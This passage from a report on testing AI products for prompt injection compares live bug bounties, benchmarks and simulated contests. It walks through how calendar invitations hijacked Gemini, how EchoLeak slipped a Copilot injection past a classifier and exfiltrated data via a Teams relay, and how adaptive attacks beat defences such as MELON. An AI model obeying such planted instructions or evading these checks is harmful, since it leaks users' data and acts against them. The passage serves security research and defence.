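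Nassi and colleagues used similar invitations and emails to get Gemini to delete a calendar event, find the user's approximate location and stream video of the user through Zoom. They also got it to send meeting titles and email subject lines to an outside website. The attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android phones.

The researchers count 14 scenarios across Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. Three of these (phishing, disinformation and a self-spreading worm) extend a related demonstration or rely on earlier work. The researchers rated ten of the 14 as high risk or worse, on a scale they adapted from car security. The paper gives no success rates, so it isn't clear how many of the attacks would meet a threshold like OpenAI's 50%. The researchers also assume, plausibly but without measuring it, that most people leave their calendars on the default setting, which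 they think lets invitations in.

This testing fitted the bounty model much better than Hacktron's did. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, in their own homes. They reported the flaws through Google's bounty programme on 22 February 2025 and agreed to Google's request to keep the findings private for 90 days while it worked on defences. Neither their paper nor Google's published response mentions a payment.

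On 26 June Google asked the researchers to include its response in the paper. The response describes the new defences as deployed, which suggests that the fix took at most about four months. Gemini now asks for confirmation before risky actions, including controlling devices. Google also improved its handling of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Its staff then reran the original attacks with many variations.

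In the same response, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of the attacks working on the real product. Perhaps Google meant that no criminal had used them.

The attack needed two faults. The orchestrator model treated a stranger's text as the user's request, and the product let it act on that text without confirmation. The confirmation step fixes the second fault and would keep the windows shut whatever the model had read. It doesn't help in another scenario, in which Google Assistant read an abusive message aloud to the user. The harm there is in what the assistant says, so Google has to rely on the classifier or the model itself to prevent it.

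### An email that could take data out of Copilot

Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, gave the name EchoLeak to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of Copilot that works inside an organisation's email, documents and chats. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email and later receive confidential information from the employee's files, without the employee clicking on anything.

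Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past Microsoft's defences. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, but Aim Labs worded the email as a request to a human reader, and the classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, followed the email's instructions, and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. A filter meant to remove outside links did not recognise the format of this one.

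At that point the employee would still have had to click the link. Aim Labs removed the need for a click by making the address point to an image, which the application tried to load automatically. Microsoft blocked images from unapproved websites, but one of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from elsewhere on request, so the data could be sent out through that service.

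The attack therefore needed one model fault and several product faults. (The classifier is probably a model too, but it counts here as part of the surrounding product because its job is to protect Copilot's model.) If Microsoft had closed only the Teams route, the attacker could still have waited for somebody to click on the link. If Copilot's model had ignored the email's instructions, there would have been no confidential data for the other weaknesses to leak, but no engineer can guarantee that a model will do so. A test of the model alone would have shown that it followed the instructions but would have missed the Teams route.

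Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft's Security Response Center. Microsoft had partly fixed it by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, and SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that Aim had withheld the details until then. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the severity as 9.3 on the industry's standard ten-point scale. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw against customers and that customers did not need to do anything.

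It is not publicly known whether Microsoft paid Aim or whether a safe harbour covered the tests. Under its 2026 rules, Microsoft's Copilot bounty covers the consumer assistant but not this business product.

Aim Labs showed that an attacker could use EchoLeak to take data, but according to Microsoft no attacker did. Nassi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory and used them to extract a user's data. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete theft of data from an AI system in real use. EchoLeak was new mainly because the victim did not have to click anything.

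Aim Labs warned customers that the problem goes beyond Copilot, and that any application might be open to similar attacks if it depends on a language model and accepts untrusted input. The company was selling a product to prevent such attacks, but the Gemini case supports its warning. In 2026 Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw that could leak information. In *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, Microsoft classes the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in input, which may or may not have involved an injection like EchoLeak. Microsoft had already fixed it and published the notice only to inform customers.

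### How the three cases compare

| | OpenAI accounts and code | Gemini and home devices | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | A picture uploaded to a forum | A calendar invitation | An email |
| Model fault | None | Gemini obeyed text in an event title | Copilot obeyed text in an email |
| Product faults | An outdated image library and a mistake in single sign-on | Device control without confirmation | Gaps in filters, automatic image loading and an approved service that relayed data |
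| Covered by a bounty | No for the forum, though OpenAI paid for the flaw on its side | Yes, reported through Google's programme | Not known |
| Payment | $6,500 | Not known | Not known |
| Time from report to repair | About 14 hours at OpenAI and two days at Discourse | About four months at most | About four months |

The repair times fit the idea that model faults take longer to fix, but three cases are too few to establish this. OpenAI could correct its login settings in an afternoon, while Google and Microsoft had to build several layers of defence around models that would still misread text. However, Hacktron had reached OpenAI's own source code, which would make any company hurry. EchoLeak also involved several product faults, and Microsoft may have spent most of the four months fixing those.

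In both cases involving a model fault, the companies changed the product as well as trying to detect hostile text. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's changes included options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. This kind of restriction is easy to test, but it makes Copilot less useful to someone who wants a summary of a client's email.

### What the totals count

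The organisations that run bounties publish totals as well as individual cases. In April 2023, about a day after OpenAI announced its first bounty, Bugcrowd's page for the programme showed 14 flaws and an average payment of $1,287.50 (Fortune, 2023). Most of the rewards were between $200 and $300, well below the average, but one was $6,500. If OpenAI had paid for all 14 flaws, the total would have been about $18,000, with more than a third going to one tester.

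These were probably all product faults, because OpenAI had excluded problems with what its models wrote. They had almost certainly existed before the announcement, which gave many more people a reason to look at OpenAI's products.

The number of testers kept growing. The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* quoted Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, who called the initial response "noisy" and said it had drawn in people who might not otherwise have joined a bounty. Such a crowd sends more reports of every kind, including invalid ones, so the number of submissions would rise much faster than the number of real flaws reported.

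The same difficulty applies to HackerOne's own figures, on a larger scale. Its head announced a 222% rise in valid AI reports, but the number of programmes with AI systems in scope had also doubled in two years. If both figures cover the same period, the average number of reports per programme rose by 61% (3.22 ÷ 2 = 1.61), and the rest of the growth came from the increase in programmes.

Even the 61% need not mean that AI products became easier to attack. Each programme may have attracted more testers or added more products to its scope. Testers also have much better tools than they had two years ago. Hacktron, for example, used Claude to find a flaw in a library that its researchers had only just begun to study. But companies have also been connecting their assistants to more mailboxes, files and devices, and each connection gives attackers something new to try, which would mean a real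 increase in flaws. To separate these explanations, HackerOne would have to publish how many people tested each product and for how long.

A total also depends on what the organisation counts as an AI vulnerability. The Gemini and Copilot attacks would qualify under almost any definition, but the Hacktron break-in is less clear. One platform might include it because it exposed ChatGPT accounts and an AI company's source code, while another might file the same two flaws under image processing and login settings and leave them out of its AI total. Most public bounties also exclude jailbreaks, which lowers the totals by keeping many model faults out of the count of valid reports.

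## Live products compared with benchmarks and simulated contests

HackerOne's total of AI flaws could rise because products have become easier to attack or because more people are attacking them. Researchers who build their own test can avoid this ambiguity by giving every system the same attacks and counting every attempt. But they are then testing an imitation of the product, which may lack the part that would stop an attack or let it through.

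### What makes a test a toy

A test is a toy if it simplifies something that determines whether an attack would work on the real product. Most tests do this to some degree.

Suppose researchers want to try Ines's calendar attack without a real mailbox. They write an email tool that returns "sent" for every command, so they never learn whether a real mail service would have rejected the address. They use a fixed set of 50 malicious invitations, and nobody rewrites an invitation after it fails. They choose a goal such as making the assistant print the word "hacked", which is easy to score but useless to a thief. They also test the model without its surrounding software, such as filters, logins and the confirmation step.

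A test can have only some of these simplifications. The table compares four types of test, including the capture-the-flag exercise, in which players prove an attack worked by extracting hidden text called a flag.

| Type of test | Tools and data | Attacks | Goal | Software around the model | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | Simulated | Fixed | Researchers choose it, and it may be artificial | Little or none | Known |
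| Capture-the-flag exercise | Simulated, with a planted secret | Players adapt them | Organisers choose it | A small application made for the exercise | Organisers can log it |
| Simulated contest | Simulated | Participants adapt them | Organisers choose it, usually to resemble a real harm | Usually little | Organisers can log it |
| Live target | Real | Testers adapt them | Testers choose it, within the scope | All of it | Usually unknown |

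These types of test overlap. For example, researchers can let people keep rewriting their attacks inside a benchmark's simulated office. Such a study can show that a test needs attackers who adapt, but not that it needs a live target.

### HackerOne's capture-the-flag exercise

In September 2025 HackerOne and the security training company Hack The Box held a ten-day exercise with 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the logs. In nine challenges, players had to get an AI system to reveal something, such as a secret code or paid content. In the other two, they had to distort its judgement, for instance by getting it to raise the priority of a support ticket.

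Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active, and 213 of those solved the easiest challenge. Only 74 solved the last one, which required them to get past access rules and extract private performance reviews. Players typically solved their first challenge about 19 minutes after opening one.

The study reports that 98% of active players solved the easiest challenge, but it defines an active player as someone who solved at least one challenge. The figure therefore excludes anyone who tried and solved nothing. Of everyone who registered, 42% solved the easiest challenge, but this understates the success rate among people who tried, because some of those who registered probably never did.

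Bozdemir and colleagues also conclude that manipulating a model's output is easier than extracting data, because active players had an average success rate of 82.5% on manipulation tasks and 74.6% on extraction tasks. Much of that gap comes from the final challenge, which counts as data extraction. Without it, the extraction average rises to about 79.7%, and the remaining gap of three points between two challenges and eight others means very little.

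In *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, HackerOne's summary of the contest, Bozdemir and Bertollo tell companies that "layered defenses still win". The results support a weaker conclusion, because 73 of the 124 players who solved at least ten challenges beat the final one within ten days.

The players also knew that each challenge had a solution, an advantage that testers of a live product lack. Ines might spend a month on an assistant without knowing whether there is anything to find. But the exercise resembled a live test quite closely in one way, because the organisers graded the outcome and not the method. They accepted solutions to the final challenge from some teams that hadn't used a feature the designers had expected them to need.

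### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs much larger simulated contests on a website called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. Gray Swan hid the models' names and gave the models rules to follow and simulated tools. In one scenario, the model was a shopping assistant that had information showing that its user was 14, and participants tried to make it buy a gun. An automatic judge assessed each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts.

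The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly in every kind of behaviour the contest targeted. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

Zou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 12.7%, calculated as successes divided by user sessions. A participant can make many attempts in one session, so the rate per attempt is lower, at 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). Both rates are legitimate, but anyone comparing this contest with another needs to know which one they are using.

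Zou and colleagues then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and replayed them on 19 models. The models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours when tested with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all behaviours when tested with ten. These rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

A later Arena contest focused on indirect injection and required the attack to stay hidden from the user. For example, an email might make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with 8,648 successes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

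The contest was easier in some ways than a real attack. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But Ines doesn't know what her victim will ask the assistant or what else is in the calendar. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

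The human participants' success rate can't be treated as an upper bound on a criminal's, because the Arena's earlier rules, published by Gray Swan, required participants to write every attack by hand, while a criminal can use software. OpenAI has since trained a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested it in the contest's scenarios against GPT-5.1, one of the models from the contest, and it succeeded much more often than the human participants had.

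Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, again on indirect injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. The agents still work in simulated environments. Gray Swan and outside testers first attack these environments to see whether an agent could escape. A person has to direct each agent, and Gray Swan bans participants who ignore an agent that is doing things it shouldn't. The company does not appear to have published the results yet.

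Results from 2026 will be hard to compare with those from the first Arena in 2024. Gray Swan's head, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that skilled participants in 2024 could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. The models have since become much more robust. Attacking an agent also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A lower success rate in 2026 could reflect more robust models, a smaller pool of capable attackers, or both.

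### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against relying on fixed attacks to test defences. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their designers had mostly used known attacks or weak automatic ones, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt to each defence. Their programs proposed attacks, scored the results, and kept and revised the most promising versions. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

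Two of the defences are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with simulated tools. Its fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive program beat both defences more than 95% of the time. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model to resist injections, and the attackers' success rate against it rose from 2% to 96%.

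MELON, another defence, runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to an injection rather than to the user. The adaptive program beat MELON 76% of the time when given no information about how it worked. When given that information, the program wrote an injection telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instructions. The two runs then no longer matched, and the success rate rose to 95%.

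A filter called PIGuard did better, holding the program to a 71% success rate, and Nasr and colleagues think filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. On a selected set of challenges, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group beat every challenge. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because they get credit for a challenge if any one of several hundred people solved it.

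Nasr and colleagues did not attack live products, and some of their methods used information that a product would normally hide, such as a filter's confidence score. Their results are therefore strong evidence for letting attackers adapt, which a simulated contest allows as well as a bounty does, but much weaker evidence on whether testing needs a live product.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show a similar but smaller gap. Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and the newer model resisted all of them. One attack appeared to succeed, but only because of a grading error. When GPT-Red could adapt its attacks in the same scenarios, it succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. According to OpenAI's announcement of the research, *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models already score too well on commonly used robustness tests for the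 tests to distinguish between them.

The 4% could be too high or too low for the real product. OpenAI left out the safeguards that surround the model in its products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and an attacker with a different style might do better.

### The same attack in simulation and in real use

Running the same attack in a real system and a simulation is the most direct way to learn what the simulation misses. *GitInject* (2026) does this for AI agents that review and repair code in automated pipelines. The researchers wrote injection tasks, ran them with five models in working pipelines, and then reproduced them in three simulators, including AgentDojo. Of the 69 cases compared, 14 succeeded in real execution and 55 failed.

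The simulators were wrong in both directions. Six tasks relied on the state of the machine running the pipeline. The simulators' imitation command line returned nothing or an error, so these attacks would have failed there whatever the model did. Two other tasks succeeded in simulation but couldn't work in the real pipeline. One tried to read an access token that the pipeline removes before the agent starts, and the other tried to send data to an outside address that the network blocks.

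A simulator that always predicted the attack would fail would have been right in 55 of the 69 cases, or 80%, but would have missed every attack that worked. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a simulator's usefulness. The researchers designed many tasks to exploit features that simulators lack, so *GitInject* shows that both kinds of error happen but not how common they are in ordinary tests.

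Researchers sometimes simulate the model as well as its surroundings. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies models that read security logs, where attackers can plant instructions. The researchers compared a simple program that imitated such a model with GPT-4o mini under 48 conditions. The correlation between the two sets of attack success rates was between 0.22 and 0.47, depending on the task, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one condition, the imitation predicted a 92% success rate for plain commands to ignore earlier instructions, but the real model's rate was 0%. The researchers had based the imitation on studies from a time when such commands worked well. For a subtler attack, the imitation predicted 95% and the actual rate was 96%.

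*INFUSE* (2026) tries 56 handwritten attacks on a basic coding agent, then repeats some of the successful ones on two commercial agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Some still worked, though less often. Because only successful attacks were repeated, the study could measure how many stop working on a commercial product but not how many work only there. EchoLeak, for example, needed a route through Microsoft Teams, so an attack of that sort would fail on a basic agent and never be retested.

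Attackers can also practise in a simulation before they attack a live product. An AI agent runs a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise in. GPT-Red then sent the live agent a message with false data that identified the sender as a trusted administrator. This attack got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

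In that case, the simulation was close enough to the live product that a successful attack worked on both. But this was only one product, presumably less protected than a bank's assistant, and the attacker had a good description of it, which outsiders testing a commercial product through a bounty rarely get.

*LivePI* (2026) tested an agent called OpenClaw on a rented server in conditions close to ordinary use, a compromise between a simulation and a live target. The paper argues that a simulated test can record that an agent tried to send a dangerous email but may miss the details that determine the harm, such as who is in the contacts, what the agent could attach and whether the message arrived. A private installation can reveal most of these details without putting a stranger's mailbox at risk. Outside testers can't build one for a product such as ChatGPT, because much of the software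 runs only on the company's servers.

### Is a live target the better guide to real risk?

People who favour live testing start from the premise, which few people dispute, that the risk to users depends on what an attacker can do to the product they use. A broken login system can expose users even if the model is very resistant to attack, while a model that follows anyone's instructions is harmless if it has no access to anything.

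One argument for live testing is that the parts of a product that benchmarks and simulations leave out often determine whether an attack succeeds. *GitInject* and the Copilot and OpenAI break-ins support this well. The missing parts can also make a live product harder to attack, since a real network may block an attack that a simulator lets through. Testing a live product is more accurate because it includes both effects.

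*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a defence can reduce successful attacks by refusing many harmless actions, so a benchmark needs to report how well the system still does its job. A live product limits how far a company can improve its score this way, because customers would soon notice if the product refused nearly half of their requests, as Anthropic's first prototype filters did.

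Real attackers adapt and look for the easiest way in. Nasr and colleagues provide good evidence that adapting matters, but participants in a simulated contest can adapt too. Live testing has a clearer advantage in letting testers choose their route. Hacktron's researchers reached ChatGPT accounts through a help forum, which a contest organiser building a simulated ChatGPT would almost certainly not have thought to include. OpenAI had also left the forum out of its bounty's scope, so a live bounty can exclude the easiest way in too.

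The last and weakest step in the argument is that bounty testers behave enough like real attackers for their results to be informative. Ines uses her own accounts, stops once she has proved the flaw and looks for the kinds of flaws that earn bounties. A criminal does none of this and may have a bigger budget.

Most of these worries disappear when an attack succeeds. If Ines's invitation takes an invoice from the real assistant, that shows the assistant is vulnerable to the attack, and no one has to guess whether a simulation resembled the real assistant. The worries matter when testers find nothing or when someone wants to compare two products.

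One objection to live testing is that companies change their products without notice. A flaw that a tester finds on Monday may be gone by Thursday because an engineer updated a filter for an unrelated reason, and a company that gets fewer reports in June than in May can't easily tell which of its changes helped. Benchmark researchers can keep using the same version of a model for as long as its maker offers it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that security results state the versions of the model and the software around it, the agent's permissions, and how much computing it could use. Outsiders testing a live product can usually record little more than the date and the model's name.

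Live results go out of date when the product changes, but fixed tests also go out of date as attackers learn new methods. Dziemian and colleagues argue that static security benchmarks do so particularly fast, because old attacks stop working and new ones appear. GPT-5.6 resisted all of their attacks that OpenAI replayed, though the companies had known about the attacks for only months.

Another difficulty is that bounty testers choose their own targets. Five hundred people might attack an assistant's calendar feature after reading about the Gemini attack while nobody tries its voice mode. A lack of reports about voice mode would then be little evidence that it is secure. Contest organisers can partly control how attention is spread. In the Arena, Gray Swan gave each model a random false name for each participant and listed the models in the order of those names, so that famous ones didn't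 attract all the attention. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Even so, participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results.

A more serious objection is that live results can't be repeated or compared. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their contest and ran them on every model that could handle them. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, which is strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to attack with this set. Nobody can compare flaws from two companies' bounties this way, because the product features, testers and rewards differ, and one company's permission doesn't cover trying the attack on its competitor.

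In contests too, many successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. The choice of attacks also strongly affects the results. Attacks that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on strong ones, but the 44 attacks in the set that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A benchmark with more attacks like those 44 would have made every model look worse. Both problems limit comparison, but the organisers could measure them because they controlled the test.

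### The missing number of attempts

Suppose a benchmark includes 300 independent attempts on an assistant and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099, so the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same upper limit.

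A benchmark result applies only to attacks like the ones in the benchmark. Testing the Spotlighting defense against thousands of AgentDojo's fixed attacks could have correctly shown an attack success rate near 1%, but it would have given almost no information about the adaptive attacks, which worked more than 95% of the time.

The attempts also have to be independent, but they may be close copies. If the 300 attempts were ten rewordings of each of 30 attacks, and every rewording behaved like its original, the researchers would have only 30 pieces of evidence, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to about 9.5%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times, and reports that training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates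 from their data but still found 63 successful attacks built on nearly the same template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel.

A company running a public bounty usually doesn't know how many attempts testers made, so it can't calculate a success rate. Suppose it receives no valid reports of prompt injection for three months. The table shows the highest success rate that the company could not rule out, at 95% confidence, for different numbers of attempts. These figures rest on the optimistic assumptions that the attempts were independent and that testers reported every success.

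| Attempts that testers made | Highest success rate the company can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 10 | 26% |
| None | 100% |

An outsider who knows only that there were no reports can't tell which row applies. The company may not know either, because the testers' messages on a live product are mixed in with those of millions of customers.

The assumption that testers report every success is also doubtful. A tester might sell the attack, think it was out of scope, or give up after failing to repeat it. A public bounty with no reports therefore sets no upper limit on the success rate without information about who was looking.

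The number of valid reports a bounty receives does not show how easy a product is to attack. Suppose one company gets 20 valid reports from 20,000 attempts and another gets five from 500. Testers succeeded 0.1% of the time against the first product and 1% of the time against the second, so the second was ten times easier to attack. Someone who saw only the reports would probably conclude the opposite. Bounties also close duplicates, so if 40 people discover the same flaw, the company may count one valid report. That is sensible for deciding what to repair and whom to pay, but it means the count measures distinct flaws rather than how often attacks succeed.

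Companies can recover some of the missing information. Anthropic could publish the number of attempts in its tests of jailbreak filters because it had invited the testers and could identify their traffic. A company with a public bounty could ask testers to register the accounts they use, then publish how many accounts were active, how many sessions they ran and which features they attacked. Some testers would forget or decline to register, so the counts would be too low, but readers could still tell a product that nobody had tested from one that had withstood 10,000 attempts.

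Even with a count of attempts, a bounty would not be equivalent to 300 independent trials, because testers learn as they go. A person might fail 400 times, understand why, and then succeed on nearly every try. In the Arena, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts over the whole contest, which suggests an average rate can be meaningful when there are hundreds of participants. But for some models the rate jumped when participants discovered a technique that worked widely. If a company's bounty has produced no reports for months, testers may just not have found such a technique yet.

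After receiving a report, the company can properly measure how often an attack on that one flaw succeeds. It can run Ines's invitation 300 times on a private copy of the assistant, then do the same with versions that other people have rewritten. If the original worked 65% of the time before the repair and none of the versions work afterwards, the company has learned much more than it could from either her report or a standard benchmark. It would still have to try a few of them on the live product, in case the copy differs in a way that matters.

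## How payment shapes what testers and companies do

Money largely determines how many people test a product and which parts they attack. Bounty testers earn no wage, so they are not paid for their time when a search finds nothing or when somebody else reports the flaw first.

### What a tester can expect to earn

A tester's expected pay from a search is the chance of a valid find, times the chance of being first to report it, times the reward. In an invented example, Ines spends 40 hours attacking an assistant for a possible $5,000 reward. She has a 10% chance of finding a valid flaw and, if she does, a 70% chance of reporting it first. Her expected pay is 0.10 × 0.70 × $5,000 = $350, or $8.75 an hour. A $20,000 reward would raise it to $35 an hour.

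The average doesn't reflect how risky this work is for Ines. She has only a 7% chance of earning anything from one such search, and about a 48% chance of earning nothing from ten of them, which would take 400 hours.

The table applies the same formula to other searches she might choose, again with invented numbers.

| Search | Chance of a valid find | Chance of being first | Reward | Hours | Expected pay per hour |
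|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep search of an old feature | 10% | 70% | $5,000 | 40 | $8.75 |
| The same search at a company that pays four times as much | 10% | 70% | $20,000 | 40 | $35.00 |
| The same, after the high reward has drawn in rivals | 10% | 35% | $20,000 | 40 | $17.50 |
| Quick check for a common mistake | 10% | 50% | $500 | 2 | $12.50 |
| Deep search of a feature launched this week | 25% | 80% | $5,000 | 40 | $25.00 |

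The quick check pays more per hour than the deep search, even though its reward is a tenth as large. A new feature pays better than an old one because nobody has yet found its easy flaws. A high reward attracts Ines, but it also attracts competitors, who reduce her chance of being first.

The formula leaves out curiosity, reputation and the hope of a job, and real testers can only guess at their chances. Researchers can still check its predictions.

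### Evidence from bounty markets

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. Most discoveries came within weeks of launch. After that, the rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to t<sup>−0.4</sup>, where t is the time since launch. By that rule, a programme in its tenth week gets about 40% as many valid reports as in its first.

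Testers also did better by moving between programmes. Rewards rose as a tester found more flaws in one programme, but the chance of finding another fell faster than the rewards rose. In the researchers' fitted model, doubling the number of flaws a tester aims to find lowers the expected payoff by about 27% within a single programme, but raises it by about 14% for someone who works across all of them. Testers apparently responded to this. In the simplest statistical analysis, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

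These results fit the prediction about new targets well. The evidence that testers follow higher pay was weaker, since the size of the newcomers' rewards had a statistically detectable effect in only one of the three versions that included it. Maillart and colleagues also had no data on hours worked, so they couldn't tell whether a fall in discoveries meant that the remaining flaws were harder to find or that fewer people were looking.

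Google provided a better test of the effect of pay in July 2024, when it raised the maximum reward for its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the flaws reported to Google in the 18 months before the change with those reported in the six months from July on. They also looked at two Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same. All the researchers had ties to Google, which let them use its private records.

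Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. Google also received reports of three more flaws a month in its most sensitive systems. The two comparison programmes showed no significant change. The number of flaws of high or critical severity rose less, by 55%, even though the average payment for them more than tripled, from about $2,300 to $7,600. Total flaws rose by about 37%, though the researchers could not clearly attribute that rise to the reward in stricter tests.

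The higher rewards did not bring in more newcomers each month, but they seem to have attracted a few very productive ones. Established testers moved towards the valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional testers respond to pay, while people who come across a flaw in ordinary use will report it as long as the reward makes up for the effort of writing it up. This is plausible, but some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' bounties. In that case, those companies lost some of what Google gained, and if every company raised its rewards at once, each would probably gain less than Google did.

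### Current rewards

Google's AI programme sets rewards by what an attack does and which product it affects. According to SecurityWeek, changing a victim's account or data can earn up to $20,000 in a flagship product, such as the Gemini apps or the AI features in Search, and up to $15,000 in a standard product, such as AI Studio. Stealing sensitive data can earn up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in Google's other AI products. The maximum payment for one find is $30,000, according to heise online's *Google: AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*. This presumably includes bonuses.

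OpenAI now pays much more for the worst security flaws. It had already raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). In November 2026 it raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average, and added the bonuses that bring its maximum to $172,000. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI multiplies the basic reward for good write-ups, gives regular testers larger bonuses through a five-tier loyalty scheme, and will run short campaigns with their own bonus pools for newly launched features. OpenAI also agreed to top up rewards from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's researchers, whom it paid on 1 September, missed that period by about a month.

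Bonus pools for new features offer testers more money to look where they are already most likely to find flaws. OpenAI has a good reason to offer them, because it wants to learn about a new feature's flaws before criminals find them. But the pools may draw testers away from older features.

OpenAI's safety bounty pays far less, with a maximum of $7,500. With the same odds and 40 hours of work, Ines could expect about $13 an hour from that maximum and about $53 an hour from a $30,000 security flaw. The odds probably differ, but a tester who can do both kinds of work has a strong reason to study logins and permissions instead of an agent's harmful behaviour. This applies beyond OpenAI, since Piao and colleagues found that no company offered more for an AI flaw than for its most severe conventional flaws.

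Maximum rewards are a poor guide to typical earnings, and a company spends little by advertising a large one if nobody earns it. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, a security software company's account of its own programme, shows how large the difference between maximum and typical rewards can be. In 2025 Sophos offered up to $80,000 for the worst kind of flaw in its Windows product. The most it paid for any flaw in that product was $2,000, and all its rewards that year came to $59,400, less than the maximum for a single find. About 420 people took part, so the average was roughly $141 each.

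Invited testers often earn more. Brown and Jaycox write that Google paid a little over $50,000 for more than 140 reports in the first year of rewards for its AI products, or about $360 per report. In April 2025 it held an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo for AI products. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the event produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or roughly $5,700 per report. That October, Google put its total rewards for AI flaws at just over $430,000. These figures can't all cover the same payments, because the first year and the Tokyo event together exceed that total. But most of the money appears to have gone to people Google had chosen, for a few days' work.

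Average earnings can also fall while total payouts grow. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, compared with about $17 million paid to 344 researchers the year before, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties. Microsoft paid a record*. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Microsoft attributed the growth to AI use in security research, but it had also widened the program's scope during the year.

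### What a flaw is worth to attackers

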